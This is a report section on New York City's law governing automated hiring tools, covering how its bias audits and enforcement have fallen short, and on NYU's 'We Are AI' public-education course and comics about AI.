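The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers that gave up the tools would also have no audit to publish, and some did so because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

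Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be that even-handed, but employers have much discretion over whether the law applies to them, and those with poor results have the most reason to decide that it does not. The published ratios are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general. They also lend some support to the NYCLU's fear, since a vendor can advertise a good ratio without showing that its product works.

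A later, broader search by Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had similar results. They collected every public audit they could find as of early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, or roughly ten firms. According to an earlier industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use some kind of hiring software. The gap shows how little the law has revealed about large employers, but it does not measure how many broke the law, because not all of that software would count as an AEDT.

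Interviews suggest some reasons why so few audits reached the public. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law and concluded that it had not created an effective auditing regime. Auditors had trouble getting data, and the interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The DCWP requires auditors to be independent but does not approve them. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem is.

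### Enforcement and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies, according to a vendor's summary, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The auditors' findings are not rulings, but the wide gap suggests that the department's checks missed a good deal.

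The DCWP had relied heavily on complaints but received only two in two years. When the state auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% were misrouted. Even a perfect helpline would have had limited use, because the department asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool and describe any notice they received. An applicant whose employer illegally gave no notice is unlikely to know that a tool was involved.

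The DCWP agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale reported that Mayor Zohran Mamdani had expanded the department's budget and staff, and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. That October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

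The rules appear not to have changed. In August 2026 the DCWP's web page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still listed only the 2023 rule and guidance. Stricter enforcement should therefore produce more audits and notices, but employers still will not have to show that their tools work.

The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how algorithmic tools affect the hiring and daily work of municipal employees, and to ask those employees for their views. The council passed it on 18 December 2025, soon after the Comptroller's audit, but the bill dates from 2024. It does not amend Local Law 144. The department must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for the study itself.

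## Teaching the public about AI and its regulation

New York City's hiring law requires employers to notify applicants about the hiring software they use and to publish an audit of its bias. These disclosures are little help to applicants who cannot understand them. In her 2020 testimony on the bill, Stoyanovich told the City Council that the law would need an informed public to be truly effective, and asked the city to invest in public education.

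Stoyanovich argued that job applicants have to understand what an employer discloses before they can act on it. They might then correct an error, contest the decision or take a certification exam to improve their chances next time. She also wanted the public to help set the standards for audits, because the aims of a hiring tool often conflict. An employer may care most about avoiding bad hires, while applicants care more about good candidates whom the tool wrongly rejects. Stoyanovich argued that data and algorithms cannot resolve such conflicts, so people have to, and those affected by the software can take part only if they know roughly how it works.

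The city's task force had recommended more public education a year earlier, but Stoyanovich said the city had not acted on the recommendation. City officials said the pandemic had slowed public engagement. She replied that the centre was already finding substantial interest online.

### The workshops on the hiring bill

The centre and Queens Public Library held three one-hour online workshops, "Uncovering Hidden Decisions: AI in Hiring", between September and November 2020. The centre's staff explained algorithms using a sourdough recipe, gave advice on resumes, described the bill and asked participants what they thought of its audits and notices. Nearly 100 people attended, from new job seekers to older professionals and freelancers, according to the NYU Center for Responsible AI's *Public Engagement Showreel Int 1894*. Another 140 watched a public forum live that November.

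Many of the questions were practical. One person asked how to reduce bias when applying as a member of a racial minority, and another asked whether there was any way to tell if a company was using AI. Someone else said, "I don't think I have a choice to not share my data." One participant thought employers should be responsible for making sure the tools work properly.

The centre compiled this record in December 2020 to encourage council members to improve the bill and involve the public. The record does not show how many people raised each concern, and the participants had chosen to attend, so it is better evidence of interest than of what New Yorkers in general wanted. It is also hard to find an effect on the law. Participants wanted to know when employers use AI, but the bill already required employers to tell them. The workshops' clearest influence was on Stoyanovich, who wrote in her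 comments on the city's draft rules that the opinions of members of the public had informed her work on audits and disclosure (Stoyanovich, 2023).

### A course without a teacher

On 19 May 2021 the centre launched "We Are AI", a free five-week course, with Queens Public Library and Peer 2 Peer University, an open-education non-profit. The course teaches the basics of AI and encourages people to influence how society uses and governs it, according to NYU Tandon's *Innovative free course empowers citizens to advocate for ethical AI* (2021). Participants need no mathematics or programming. *Empowering Communities* (Huang, Gascó-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a public hearing that the library hosted for the city's task force, where library staff noticed a growing demand for information about AI.

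The course is a learning circle, in which a small group of volunteers study together without a teacher. One or two facilitators, who need no expertise in AI, organise the meetings and guide the discussion from prepared materials. The course has five 90-minute sessions and no homework. In a session, the group usually does a warm-up, watches a video of about ten minutes, works on an exercise in pairs or small groups and then compares answers. Anyone who finishes the course can lead the next group, so it could in principle spread without the centre's staff.

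Stoyanovich, Lewis and colleagues (2025), in *We Are AI*, describe the five modules:

1. **What is AI?** Participants learn how algorithms, data and decisions fit together.
2. **Learning from data.** Using examples such as a smart light and credit card fraud, participants learn how software makes predictions and why people must decide which mistakes it should avoid.
3. **Who lives, who dies, who decides?** Participants discuss the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway trolley, and then the ethics of self-driving cars.
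4. **All about that bias.** Participants look for sources of bias in a simulated hiring system.
5. **We are AI!** Participants study a fictional child-protection agency that uses software to estimate a child's risk of injury or death, and consider how they could influence the rules for such systems.

In the first module's main exercise, everyone writes a recipe for chicken noodle soup, and the group discusses whose is best. There is no right answer, because a parent may care about nutrition and a cafe owner about ease of preparation, and a recipe that suits a home kitchen may not suit a school cafeteria. Similarly, hiring software that suits an employer with a thousand applications to read may not suit an applicant with an unusual career. The exercise illustrates why Stoyanovich wants the public involved in setting standards, but it does not teach participants how to read an impact ratio.

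The fourth module uses a classification of bias that Friedman and Nissenbaum published in 1996. Pre-existing bias comes from society, technical bias from how developers build a system, and emergent bias from how people later use it. Participants look for all three at "Stock Mart", a fictional company with a highly discriminatory hiring system. A resume-screening tool at Amazon, which Stoyanovich described in her 2020 testimony, is a real example of pre-existing bias. It learned to prefer men, most likely from the company's past hiring, and penalised resumes containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain".

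After a trial with its staff, Queens Public Library ran the course for the public twice, starting in March 2022. The course reached very few of the borough's 2.4 million people and was a small part of the more than 50,000 events and activities the library holds each year. In late 2024, Huang and colleagues interviewed 15 members of the library's staff, who said that feedback had been generally positive but that some patrons who knew little about AI still found the course difficult. When trained staff left, the library also lost the knowledge it needed to keep such programmes going.

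### How well the course worked at NYU

Stoyanovich and colleagues evaluated two later runs of the course for NYU librarians and other staff. Participants rated their understanding of responsible AI out of 10 before and after.

| | Summer 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | NYU, in person | NYU Abu Dhabi, online |
| Participants | 15, including 9 librarians | 26, including 15 librarians |
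| Completed both surveys | 12 | 18 |
| Average rating before | 4.08 | 4.19 |
| Average rating after | 6.33 | 5.89 |

All respondents reported at least a moderate improvement, and two-thirds called it substantial or very substantial. But most still described their understanding of algorithms as fuzzy or moderate, even though the course begins with that subject. The researchers report survey completion rates of 92.3% and 85.7%, but these exclude people who skipped the first survey. Of all participants, 80% completed both surveys in the summer and 69% in the autumn.

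Participants liked the comics, the case studies and the learning circle. Two librarians from the summer group led the autumn course, which is good evidence that newcomers can run it. The average gain was smaller in their course, at 1.7 points compared with 2.25, but the location, format and participants had also changed, so the new facilitators may not have contributed to the difference.

Other parts of the course worked less well. Facilitators needed more guidance, and the same people often ended up together in small groups. The child-protection case depended on an American institution that may mean little to people elsewhere. Several participants also wanted "concrete" and "actionable" steps for improving AI. The lack of such steps is a serious gap in a course meant to prepare people to take part in decisions about AI.

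The surveys measured how well people thought they understood AI. Nobody tested what they knew, and a person's confidence can rise simply because the vocabulary has become familiar. The surveys also had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from the heavy news coverage of ChatGPT that year. The participants were university employees who had volunteered, most of them librarians, so the results may not apply to job seekers at a public library.

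There is also little evidence about what participants did after the course. Some planned to share less personal data or start their own learning circles, but the evaluation did not follow up on those plans. A few others did volunteer to lead the course. Stoyanovich and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs more rigorous evaluation. One useful test would be to give a real hiring notice and audit summary to people who had taken the course and to people on a waiting list, then compare how well each group could explain them and work out what to do next.

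### Comics about bread and bias

Stoyanovich makes comics with Falaah Arif Khan, who also worked on the centre's missing-data experiments. Their first series, "Data, Responsibly", began in 2020 with "Mirror, Mirror", a volume on bias and exclusion in AI that has since been translated into French. They wanted anyone to be able to enjoy the series, but it is mainly for readers who already know some data science. In Government Technology's *Comic Book Bridges Gap Around Education in AI, Ethics*, Stoyanovich said that humour makes an intimidating subject feel approachable. The pair also tried to make the comic accessible to blind readers. Screen readers at first read the text in the wrong order, and the pair fixed this with help from an outside tester, Chancey Fleet.

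The second series, "We are AI", is for the general public and has one volume for each module of the course. It is available in English, Spanish and Ukrainian, and the first volume is also available in Greek as Stoyanovich and Arif Khan's *Η ΤΝ είμαστε εμείς #1* (2023). The licence, CC BY-NC-ND 4.0, lets people share the panels for non-commercial purposes if they credit the creators and change nothing. A teacher can put a panel in a lecture, but needs permission to distribute a version with a newer example.

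The first volume, Stoyanovich and Arif Khan's *What is AI?* (2021), explains AI by comparing it to baking bread. The recipe is the algorithm. The data include the quantities of the ingredients, the oven temperature and the baker's opinion of the finished loaf. The decisions include when to take the bread out and which recipe to keep.

A rule-based algorithm is like a recipe from a baker who knows exactly what to do and can write down every step. An algorithm that learns from data works roughly like a baker who only remembers how a good sourdough tasted, so tries different combinations and keeps those that come closest. Stoyanovich and Arif Khan then define AI as a system in which algorithms use data to make decisions for us or help us make them.

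The comic moves on to a robot vacuum cleaner, a chess computer and finally hiring. People can tell fairly easily whether a floor is clean or who won a game, but it is much harder to tell whether an employer hired the best candidate. The comic also raises the question of whether we want AI to make such decisions at all.

Teachers outside the centre have used the volume. H2O's *AI and the Law*, an open casebook, assigns it so that all students start with the same basic understanding.

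Neither the course nor the comics appear to cover chatbots or AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. The course website still describes five modules, and the English comics date from 2021. Participants in the 2023 runs noticed that generative AI was missing. Stoyanovich and colleagues replied that they had deliberately chosen examples to show that context often matters more than the technology's sophistication. That is a reasonable defence of the soup recipe, but people also need to know that a chatbot can invent an answer. The researchers were developing a chatbot module, with examples such as a New York City chatbot that often gave businesses incorrect legal advice.

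Queens Public Library has started its own workshops on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, some of them in Mandarin and Spanish. These mainly teach people to use the tools for tasks such as writing a resume. In a talk at the United Nations in February 2026, Stoyanovich warned that errors by AI agents can trigger actions as well as misinform decisions, according to NYU Tandon. She also presented "Happy Birthd-AI", a children's story she co-wrote, in which a boy lets an AI system take over his plans for his mother's birthday and is left with a hollow result.

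### Courses for students, professionals and legislators

The centre designs different courses for different groups, an approach it calls "stakeholder-first". In *Responsible AI literacy*, Domínguez Figaredo and Stoyanovich (2023) reviewed existing AI education projects and found that most taught programming to schoolchildren. Such projects neglect adults who want to understand how automated decisions affect them but don't want to write code. They propose identifying the audience first, then choosing content and teaching methods to suit it. In hiring, for instance, an applicant needs to understand a notice, an auditor needs to know how to calculate an impact ratio, and a legislator needs to know what an audit can miss.

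NYU students can take Responsible Data Science, a semester-long technical course on subjects such as fairness, data protection and transparency. Stoyanovich, Andrew Bell and Oded Nov produced the algorithmic transparency playbook, a public course for practitioners on making automated systems more transparent. In *Using Case Studies to Teach Responsible AI to Industry Practitioners* (2024), Stoyanovich, Kreis de Paula and colleagues propose interactive case studies because the field lacks established materials for teaching people who work in industry.

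On 21 May 2025 Stoyanovich gave an "AI 101" presentation to New York State legislators and their staff, according to *Welcome to the Center for Responsible AI at New York University*. That September the centre launched the New York AI Exchange, which brings together education, research, policy and practice to strengthen AI in New York. A list of events is little evidence of what legislators learned or whether they voted differently.

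RAI for Ukraine has produced more so far, although it trains researchers rather than the public. It began in June 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, as a six-week research programme. Students work remotely with mentors abroad and receive academic credit and stipends. By July 2025 the programme had supported more than 70 students from 12 Ukrainian universities and produced 17 peer-reviewed publications, according to Ukrainet's *Responsible AI for Ukraine* (2025). That autumn it selected 40 new fellows from nearly 90 applications. One group studied how the war displaced students who were finishing high school and published the results in *Nature Communications*.

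### Whose responsibility it is

Public education can shift work from institutions to the people they affect. *Enabling Inclusive Civic Engagement in AI Initiatives*, by Huang, Gascó-Hernandez and Gil-Garcia, warns that needing technical knowledge can place a significant burden on marginalised groups that want a say in how organisations design AI. The paper also discusses "participation washing", in which organisations invite marginalised people to take part and end up exploiting them. On this point it cites, among other works, one by Mona Sloane, who worked at the centre. These objections concern participation in AI projects more than courses, but they apply to any plan that relies on ordinary people to keep powerful organisations in check.

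"We Are AI" is somewhat open to this criticism. One of its messages is that everyone is responsible for AI, and one comic panel shows a "culpability line-up". But a job applicant does not choose the software an employer uses and usually cannot refuse it. The workshop participant who saw no choice about sharing data understood the situation well enough, and more education would not have given them one.

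Stoyanovich argues that people need both education and legal protection. NYU Tandon's *Far more than just a tool* quotes her as saying that guardrails should be "both legal and lived", and she also calls for rigorous evaluation and impact assessments. Her 2020 testimony took the same position, recommending stronger audits, clearer disclosure and public education, in that order. This largely answers the charge that she wants education to replace regulation. It helps applicants less under the current law, because enforcement has depended largely on their complaints.

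Education is more useful when the public also helps to set the rules, but there is little sign of that yet. Huang and colleagues found that Queens Public Library's AI programmes had raised awareness and taught skills but had not fully involved people in decisions about AI. The main example of civic engagement they found was the library's hearing for the city's task force, held before "We Are AI" existed.
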